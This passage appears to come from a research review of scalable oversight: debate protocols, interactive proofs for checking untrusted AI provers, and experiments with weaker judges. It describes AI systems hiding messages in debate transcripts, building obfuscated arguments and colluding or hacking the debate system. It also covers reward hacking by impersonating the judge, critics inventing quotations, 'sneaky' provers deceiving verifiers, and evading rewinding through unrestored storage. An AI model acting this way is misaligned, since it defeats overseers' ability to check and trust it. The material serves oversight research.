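The judge cannot fix this by rejecting every argument that the opponent says contains an error, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, sound argument. In both debates, one side calls the argument reliable, and the other insists that it contains an error but cannot point to it. Every step the judge examines in the sound argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the unsound one.

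Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example to fool anyone in practice, since the honest side can offer a much shorter proof that the primality test works. Their worry comes from debates that people held about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string moves. They found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, using roughly this recipe:

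- Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
- Make sure that it would support your answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly have chosen it.
- Argue for your answer from the subclaim, then defend the subclaim in the same way.

After enough repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost any conclusion. Honest arguments can look similar. In the examples, honest arguments already had about 30 steps each when less than half the tree was filled in. The widest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side.

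This evidence comes from a small group of human debaters working on a few questions, so it shows that the tactic is available but not how often a trained AI system would find it. The theoretical conclusion doesn't depend on those debates. Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in MA, the version of NP with a randomized verifier. Doubly-efficient debate already covers the conclusions in MA.

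### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by making the opponent's job easier. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the error. The prover must then show that one of these estimates is wrong.

In each round, the prover splits the current claim into a few subclaims, and the opponent, now called the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether its estimate is too high, too low or about right. The prover gains reward if it correctly predicts how the estimator's later answers will differ from its earlier ones, and loses reward if it predicts wrongly. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's answer, so the estimator is penalized if it remains consistently wrong.

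Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives the whole argument a 0 chance of being sound, each half 1/2, each quarter 3/4, and so on up to 1,023/1,024 for a single step. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing as the debate narrows to one step. If it then bets that the estimate for that step is too low, it almost always gains 1/1,024, but about once in 1,024 debates the step is false and it loses 1,023/1,024, so its average gain is zero. In the original form of debate, an opponent that couldn't locate the false step would have lost nearly every time.

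If all 1,024 steps are true but the estimator gives the same answers, the honest prover makes the same bet and gains 1/1,024 every time. The judge would need about a thousand debates to tell this prover from the dishonest one, and by then people might as well have checked every step. A little doubt spread across a long chain of necessary steps is thus enough to defeat an honest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call stability.

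A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For instance, suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. This conclusion is wrong only if at least a quarter of the favorable studies are flawed. If a randomly chosen quarter of them are flawed, each is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead needs every one of q steps, a single error at a random step makes it wrong, even though each step is wrong with probability only 1/q, so ρ is q.

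The theorem has two parts, for a debate with d rounds:

- An honest prover with a stable decomposition, who knows the answers to all the subclaims, earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator.
- Against any prover, stable or not, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is how often the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more.

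A prover that always lies earns almost no reward, even if its arguments are unstable and obfuscated. When stability fails, the protocol rejects sound arguments rather than accepting false ones. Splitting each claim into ten subclaims over three rounds produces 1,000 final steps. Ignoring constant factors, a decomposition with ρ = 2 then needs about eight debates to reveal an honest prover's advantage, while one with ρ = 10 needs about 1,000.

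Stability excludes the arguments this report began with, logical derivations that one wrong line can ruin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a proof assistant (software that lets a computer check proofs), and use prover-estimator debate for claims supported by many pieces of uncertain evidence. That division seems right, but it means this kind of debate can only supplement formal proof checking.

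Even for stable arguments, the guarantee is limited. The computation the estimator needs grows in proportion to 2^(3q)/η², so each round can have only a few subclaims, and η must be smaller than the honest prover's reward. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, η has to be below 1/4,096, which multiplies the computation by about 17 million. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its method of constructing one would need the true answers at every stage, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The guarantee also concerns average rewards and doesn't ensure a correct verdict in each debate. According to the July 2026 revision, three of the six researchers found and repaired an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

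### A correct verdict with a hidden message

Debate can also produce a correct verdict while one debater pursues another goal. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give each debater two objectives. The task objective is to win, and the latent objective is anything else the debater might want from the exchange. In their analysis, the latent objective is to reveal something about a matter the judge never asked about. For example, a debater might prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame.

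Their model uses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which human judgments vary. At each step the prover must report a probability, and the opponent tolerates small errors because both sides work from samples. The prover shifts every report slightly upwards if the hidden answer is "yes" and slightly downwards if it is "no". The prover's chance of winning hardly changes if the shift Δ stays below 1/(16d), where d is now the protocol's precision parameter and equals 150 when K is 1.

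The hidden message builds up over the debate. The total shift over T steps grows like ΔT and the random noise like √T, so the message becomes readable once Δ²T is near 1. With Δ at 1/2,400, that takes around 5.8 million steps, ignoring constant factors. Holland and colleagues prove that the information disclosed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the judge has learned the whole answer. (Their discussion gives the rate as ΔT, which the theorem doesn't support.)

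One could object that a debater who shades every estimate isn't honest, and that the protocol just fails to detect this. An example in the paper's appendix avoids this objection. A program searches a list for any marked entry, and three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but the program returns one from that half three times out of four, so its answer also gives information about where the other marked entries are. A prover with several valid proofs is similarly free to choose which one to give.

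The whole exchange can therefore be unsafe even when the answer and the opponent are honest, so the judge's side also has to check for patterns across many steps. Holland and colleagues let the opponent complain that the prover's reports have drifted in one direction over the last W steps, and the verifier then audits those steps. A prover whose shift is at least 1/(d√W) wins with probability at most 1/150, while an unbiased prover with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5. Longer windows catch smaller shifts but give the verifier more to audit. This works only against a steady drift, and Holland and colleagues don't claim that it keeps other messages out of the transcript. They report no experiments, and they measure the information that the judge could extract, whether or not the judge notices it or is harmed by it.

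### Relying on an honest and equally able opponent

Every guarantee above requires the side with the correct answer to play well. The theorems don't guarantee that the verifier will reject a false claim if the opposing system misses the error or keeps quiet about it.

The opponent needs only a reason to expose errors, not a truthful character, and it has that reason if exposing errors is the only way to win. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, but developers can match the two sides' ability fairly easily by using the same trained network for both. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest opponent that can redo the computation beats a dishonest prover of any strength. But in prover-estimator debate, the opponent must be able to do more computing than the prover, by a factor that the theorem bounds.

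But rewarding a system for exposing errors doesn't guarantee that training will teach it to expose them. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and lose the skill of catching lies because they no longer meet any. If one then starts lying again, it wins. They also consider a debater that hacks the system running the debate so that both sides win. Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but would gain nothing by reporting a hack that had already succeeded.

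Using one network for both sides makes their abilities equal, but it also means they tend to miss the same errors. If both copies accept the same false premise, the judge can reach the wrong verdict even though neither lies. The copies would also have a reason to cooperate if they shared an aim that conflicted with the judge's, at least once their rewards no longer depended on the result.

An opponent's failure to report errors matters most after training, when the system is in use. In the arrangement that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, people judge disputed steps during training, but afterwards users trust the prover's answer unless the opponent objects, with no human judge involved. Users can't tell whether an opponent that doesn't object has found no error or is withholding one. If a conclusion has a formal proof, the user can run a checker instead of relying on the opponent, but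 if it depends on human judgment, the lack of an objection may be the only evidence the user has.

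## Can one untrusted system be checked without an honest opponent?

In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no protocol with a single untrusted prover lets a verifier efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. Intuitively, as Chen and colleagues explain, if the output depends on every oracle answer being correct, the verifier has to check them all.

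Suppose a task asks people 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. The true number is 500, so the output should be "even". A dishonest prover picks one question at random, pretends that people gave the opposite answer, and otherwise acts exactly as an honest prover would. If the verifier itself asks people 50 of the questions, it has a 5% chance of asking the altered one. If it misses that question, everything it sees fits an honest proof that the number is odd, so it accepts.

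Cryptography doesn't help, because this prover needs no more computing power than an honest one. Without an opponent to point out the altered answer, the verifier would have to ask nearly all 1,000 questions to be likely to find it.

### Computations that tolerate a few wrong answers

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues proposed a way around this for a restricted class of tasks. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The odd-or-even task isn't robust, because a single change reverses the output. A majority vote in which 600 of 1,000 people said "yes" is robust for ε up to 9.9%, since 100 answers have to change before "yes" loses its majority.

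If a computation is robust with ε at 1%, its output is still correct when up to 1% of the recorded answers are false. A prover that claims a wrong output must therefore have falsified more than 1% of them. One random check misses the fraud with probability below 0.99. The probability that 110 checks all miss it is below 0.99^110, or about one third, and with 1,375 checks it falls below one in a million. These figures are the same whether the computation asks a thousand questions or a billion.

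The verifier must also confirm that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output, and that the sampled questions would arise in the computation, since the prover could otherwise give true answers to irrelevant questions. When the questions are fixed in advance, both checks are ordinary computations with no oracle steps, so the prover can use methods built on sum-check to show that they pass.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

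In many tasks, later questions depend on earlier answers. A reviewer might first ask which country's law governs a contract, and then ask questions about that country's law. A false answer to the first question would change every later question, and the prover could answer all of those truthfully. Chen and colleagues count this as a single wrong answer. A computation of this kind is robust only if it reaches the same output even when a few early mistakes change the questions that follow.

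Dependent questions also give the prover a new way to cheat. The verifier needs the first-round answers to confirm that a second-round question was the right one to ask, but it has read only a few of them. Many slightly different lists of answers would agree with those few, so the prover could use one list to justify one question and another to justify the next.

Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover commit to its answers at the start. The prover sends a checksum of each round's list, designed so that any two different lists that are both close to the correct one have different checksums. The prover must then use the same list throughout. A cryptographic version replaces the checksum with a short fingerprint from a hash function.

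The table shows the resources their four protocols use, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors and the overhead of reducing the probability of error. Here n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of oracle questions in the computation, D is the length of the computation's longest chain of steps, and d is the number of rounds of dependent questions.

| Setting | Sound against | Verifier's oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds of exchange |
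|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | every prover | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Robust, dependent questions | every prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with hash functions | provers limited to polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | provers limited to polynomial time | 1 | n | logarithmic |

Soundness against every prover takes many steps because of the term εℓD, which is a million steps for a million questions fixed in advance, a chain of 100 steps and an ε of 1%. A computation that tolerates 1% of wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%, so the verifier can set ε to 0.01% and reduce the term to 10,000 steps. But it then needs around 10,000 oracle queries instead of a few hundred, which is a bad tradeoff if people have to answer them.

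### Oracles that follow a polynomial

The result in the last row of the table assumes, instead of robustness, that the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial and that the verifier can query this polynomial at any point.

Suppose the oracle squares its input modulo 101, and the computation queries it at 3, 5 and 7. The polynomial G(u) = 2u + 1 gives these queries at u = 1, 2 and 3, and F(u) = (2u + 1)² gives the answers. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that these answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random u, say 10, and the prover reveals that G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 37. The verifier queries the oracle at 21 and also gets 37.

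If the prover had changed the last answer from 49 to 50, it would have needed a different F. A false F of degree 2 agrees with the true one at no more than two of the 101 points. At u = 10 the false F equals 73, which differs from the true value, so a single query there detects the change.

Chen and colleagues suggest applying the method to databases, since any database can be extended to a polynomial. But whoever runs the database must honestly calculate the polynomial's values between the entries. The method doesn't work for human judgments, because people can answer only the original questions. The commitments also rely on a structured lattice problem being hard, and Anthropic's draft algorithm of December 2026 attacks some problems of that general kind.

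### Rewinding the prover

Unlike most provers in cryptography, an AI model may run on a computer that the verifier controls. The verifier can then save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. Guan and colleagues call protocols that use this ability "rewindable interactive proofs".

Suppose the prover has worked out a long list of oracle answers, and the verifier wants to read entries 17 and 400. In an ordinary exchange, a dishonest prover could choose entry 400 to fit its answer for entry 17. To prevent this, the verifier saves the prover's state before asking about entry 17 and restores it before asking about entry 400. The restored prover has no trace of the earlier question, so its reply to every possible question was fixed when the verifier saved the state, as if it had published the whole list. Doubly-efficient debate gets the same effect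 by questioning separate copies of a model.

The prover's list also includes the result of every step of the computation, in an encoded form that lets the verifier recover a few entries reliably without reading the rest. For a computation with n input bits, m output bits and S elementary steps, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the protocol has these costs:

- The verifier spends about n + m + S steps once, to read the description of the computation, and then about n + m + 1/ε steps on each input.
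- The verifier makes O(1/ε) oracle queries.
- The honest prover's time is proportional to n + m + S, plus about 1/ε.
- The two sides exchange O(log(n + m + S)) rounds of messages.

A false output passes with probability at most one third, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. With ε at 1%, each run samples 180 oracle answers. Running the protocol 26 times reduces the error below 2^−40 and takes 4,680 queries. The verifier has to read the whole description once because a change to a single step could change the output. This is worthwhile when the same procedure will run on many inputs.

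Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle is a small classifier that takes only six pixels of an image as input and identifies the correct digit 59.4% of the time. The computation runs it on many random six-pixel samples of one image and reports whether a majority support a given digit. Each run had an error probability of at most 2^−40, and the table gives medians over about 50 images.

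| Views in the vote | Verifier's oracle queries | Time to count the votes directly | Verifier's time, relative to direct counting | Prover's time, relative to direct counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 953 microseconds | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 59 times |

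The number of queries hardly changes as the vote grows more than 260,000-fold. The times make the protocol look worse than it would be in practice, because the classifier's answers were computed in advance and only had to be looked up to be counted. If a person needed a minute for each answer, the 80 queries would matter far more than the milliseconds.

The experiment is nevertheless a very favorable case. Guan and colleagues chose images on which the vote was robust, and the median ε was about 0.3. At an ε of 0.01, the same level of certainty would take about 2,800 queries. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority vote.

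The guarantee holds only if the saved state contains everything the prover can remember. If a cheating model can write to storage that the verifier doesn't restore, it can keep notes there about earlier questions, and the protocol is no longer sound. An AI agent with a notes file, web access or a channel to other agents doesn't meet this condition unless the verifier also rewinds those or cuts them off. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of saving and restoring, although restoring a real model requires copying its state each time.

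### Signed answers

Another approach drops the robustness requirement and has the oracle sign its answers. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) arrived at it through a question about privacy in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* A company might want to convince a partner that a drug molecule passes a set of laboratory tests without disclosing the molecule's structure. A zero-knowledge proof is one that discloses nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

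A proof can't always keep the prover's information private when the computation uses an oracle, even if the verifier may work as long as the computation itself takes. Suppose the oracle is a table of random results, with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, and the claim is that some molecule passes every test. If none does, a dishonest prover can pick a molecule at random and pretend that it passed. The verifier can catch this only by testing that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Until then the exchange looks just like an honest one, so the verifier must also learn the structure when the claim is true. The result extends to debate. Private proofs may still be possible for some real tests, because real results are not independent random bits.

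Signatures avoid both the privacy problem and the earlier impossibility result. Whoever answers a question uses a secret key to sign the question and answer together, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In the odd-or-even task, the prover would collect 1,000 signed answers and give a succinct argument that it holds a valid signature for each and that those answers together lead to the claimed output. The prover would have to forge a signature to alter an answer, and the verifier doesn't have to ask people any questions.

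Chiesa and colleagues assume that collision-resistant hash functions exist, so the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. They also assume that the signer signs only genuine answers and keeps the signing key secret. The signer could be a physician for medical judgments, a laboratory for test results, or trusted hardware for the output of a database.

A more serious drawback for oversight by people is that someone has to make and sign all 1,000 judgments, so the method reduces the verifier's work but not the total amount of human work. It suits databases and laboratory records much better, because the signed answers exist anyway or take little effort to produce.

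### When a person carries out the checks

In the protocols above, people only answer the verifier's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* considers a person as the verifier, one who may carry out a check wrongly. The person chooses what to check, and the model supplies the details. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or time runs out first.

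For the guarantees to hold, whoever applies the method has to supply two upper bounds for each round, one on how often a false claim passes the check, whatever the model says, and one on how often the person makes a mistake. Given these bounds, the threshold keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level. If the threshold can be reached in the time allowed, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

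The paper's main example is a conference schedule that the model claims has no conflicts. If the schedule has 100 requirements, checking one at random has at least a 1% chance of exposing a bad schedule. An organizer who never errs would need 299 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting a schedule with one conflict to 5%, but could check every requirement in only 100. An organizer who errs in 1% of checks would get through 299 of them without error only 5% of the time, so the guarantee that a good schedule will pass would be almost worthless. As in the odd-or-even task, the problem is that the claim depends on every requirement.

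Random checks work much better when each one tests the whole claim. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two 100 × 100 tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The verifier picks a random column r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes around 30,000 steps, while multiplying A and B directly takes about a million. A wrong C fails the check at least half the time, so it passes five correctly performed checks at most once in 32 times. A person with a 1% error rate per check would complete all five correctly 95% of the time. On the paper's assumptions about how demanding each task is, five such checks keep both kinds of error within the chosen limits, while multiplying the tables directly with the same effort does not.

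Those assumptions haven't been tested on people. The paper's simulations used a second language model as the verifier for answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues leave for future work the question of which realistic oversight tasks are robust. Their leading example, a long legal contract, is doubtful because if exactly one passage in 1,000 is wrong, changing the answer about that passage changes the overall answer from "no" to "yes". Guan and colleagues' example, an audit of a company's records, may similarly depend on one incriminating email. Averages and lopsided votes are robust, but claims that nothing is wrong usually aren't, and these are often the most important for safety.

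Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy may make many tasks robust, for example by having several people answer each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against random honest mistakes but does little against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose 101 people answer each of the 1,000 questions in the odd-or-even task and agree on every one. The prover can reverse the output by falsifying 51 of the 101,000 answers, or 0.05%. The verifier would need about 2,200 checks to keep the chance of missing this to one third, which is more than it would need to ask each original question once.

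The honest prover also has to know the oracle's answers exactly. If it gets them by asking people every question, the protocol saves the verifier work, but people still have to answer every question. If it instead predicts them with 99.9% accuracy, it passes 110 checks 90% of the time but 1,375 checks only 25% of the time, because a single mismatch leads to rejection. The protocols also treat each answer as fixed, whereas people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers.

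All of this assumes that the verifier can describe the computation it wants done but is too weak to carry it out. Chen and colleagues list tasks without such a description as an open problem. People can write a procedure for reviewing a contract passage by passage, but nobody has a list of questions whose answers would settle which of several research plans is most promising. An AI system could propose such a list and prove that it had followed it, but people would still have to judge whether those were the right questions.

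## What have experiments with weaker judges found?

In experiments, the verifier is usually a person or a small language model that reads arguments and gives a verdict, rather than an exact program. Nobody has proved that such a judge is sound, so researchers measure how often it is wrong on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not.

Most studies of debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Experimenters usually make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser gets half the questions wrong.

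### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to choose between true and false statements about ten little-known technologies. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or focused on exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

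Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is reasonably well supported, but the evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker. The debate group started 10 points lower and finished 9 points higher. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and in groups that small, chance alone would produce a final gap of 9 points about a quarter of the time.

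People were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate. Verdicts given with more confidence were somewhat more reliable. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Language models judging debates on the same topics gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (which may be chance), and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models were right about 85% of the time before they read anything, so their results mostly show whether debate disturbs correct beliefs and provide little evidence about whether it can supply missing knowledge.

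Carro and colleagues also tried juries. The accuracy of people's group votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after a debate, and discussion among the jurors didn't improve it further. In seven-judge panels made up of copies of a single model, outvoted judges gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones during discussion (16.5% of the time versus 8.6%). The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models, with judges giving up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%.

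### When a critic helps a model judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments. In the consultancy baseline, there was no critic and the proposer defended its own answer, so it did not have to argue for an assigned one.

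The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the judge improved when a critic joined. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100. It gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

| Task | Debater, and its solve rate | Judge, and its solve rate | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
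| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the pattern. Debate helped the first Qwen pair (8.5 points apart) but not the second (13.2 points apart). In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. For example, a critic might supply an input that makes a program fail, and the judge could then trace it through the code. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge,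 and the judge summarized the objections instead of testing them. The two conditions were either both met or both unmet in all five pairs, so it's unclear which matters more.

Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

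An adversarial format may not suit the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. The weakest judge was 6.3% more accurate on average than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

Earlier results favored debate most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, debaters quoted from a story hidden from the judge. Khan's team found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael cautions that the AI judge in that comparison believed the consultant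 about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a better-calibrated judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and still found that training helped debate but not consultancy.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind gave judges the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of debate's earlier success therefore came from debaters finding the relevant passages for the judge. That is useful, but it differs from helping a judge follow an inference when the judge already has all the premises.

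### Training against a weaker judge

A debate protocol meant for training has to keep working when a debater learns the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

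The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself and stayed fixed during training. A more capable Gemini model learned both to write solutions and to criticize them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's reward was the share against it.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training against the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training against known answers. The stability matters more than the two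 extra points, because developers who don't know the answers can't tell when to stop training.

However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the experimenters weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. A rebuttal from the solver helped the weakened judge considerably. Telling the critic to act as an "honest broker" had no effect on what it eventually learned, because it was rewarded only for winning.

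Other attempts have gone less well. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and others in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the ones that won. Including a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little. Prover-estimator debate replaces the search for an error with probability estimates. Guan and Hou report in *When Debate Fails* that training with this method consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, so training did not find the good estimator that the theorem guarantees.

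### Prover-verifier games

In 2024 researchers at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker party can check without an opposing debater. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used grade-school math problems with known answers and repeated this loop:

1. Train a small verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each.
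2. Train a larger prover, telling it at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. The sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, return both models to their starting state, and begin again.

Each round therefore shows the verifier the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find new tricks, and its errors became subtler. Its solutions went from containing several obvious mistakes to sometimes containing a single wrong step, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation.

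Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to give correct answers. It became the most accurate prover, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on. The prover from the game became much more accurate than the untrained model and stayed about as easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap in accuracy between it and the prover trained only for correctness a "legibility tax".

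Over the rounds, the contractors got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although the latter result comes from a pilot with design flaws. If it holds, the method also trains a model that is better at deceiving people who are short of time. The game worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's training compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

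*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and trains a second to translate the finished solution into a form that a verifier can check. This maintained the system's accuracy and appeared to make solutions clearer, but the researchers had not yet tested the solutions on people.

### Changing the protocol

A prover-verifier game in which the prover sends a single solution uses only a small part of what interactive proofs offer. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day treat such games as part of a larger family, propose several new protocols, and compare them with existing ones in theory and in experiments. In one experiment, the task is to decide whether two networks are isomorphic, meaning that relabeling the points of one gives the other. In the other, language models decide whether code is valid.

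The network problem shows how much a protocol can matter. A prover can show that two networks are isomorphic by sending the relabeling, which the verifier can check quickly. Nobody knows how to write a short proof in every case that two networks are not isomorphic, but the verifier can test the claim by secretly picking one of the two, shuffling its labels, and asking the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a sufficiently capable prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy contains no clue, so any prover guesses correctly only half the time and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds. Unlike sum-check, this protocol requires the verifier to keep its random choices secret.

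*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) has language-model agents play the prover in this protocol, with an exact program as the verifier and ten minutes for each run. One of its constructions starts from two different 16-point networks in which every point has six neighbors and any two points share exactly two neighbors, so counting neighbors can't tell the networks apart. Because the verifier is exact, soundness follows from the theorem, and the experiment only needs to measure whether an agent can play the honest prover.

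### Success rates across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues matched models against one another in four games and gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent. An overseer has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with an equal rating, and wins one game in eleven against an opponent rated 400 points higher. Each model also has a general rating, taken from a website where people compare models' answers. The researchers fitted lines to the results to relate skill at each game to general ability.

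The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the one hidden killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | pick the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | spot malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

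A judge who tosses a coin also succeeds half the time, so debate's large lead over the other methods is less impressive than it looks. More encouragingly, on three of the four question sets, better models made better judges and better debaters were no harder to judge.

The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, and nesting helps only in games that already favor the overseer. Suppose that each side's skill at the game rises point for point with its general rating, and that the two are evenly matched when their general ratings are equal. Overseeing a model rated 400 points higher then succeeds 9% of the time in one step, but only 6% of the time in two steps of 200 points. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps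 succeed 58% of the time.

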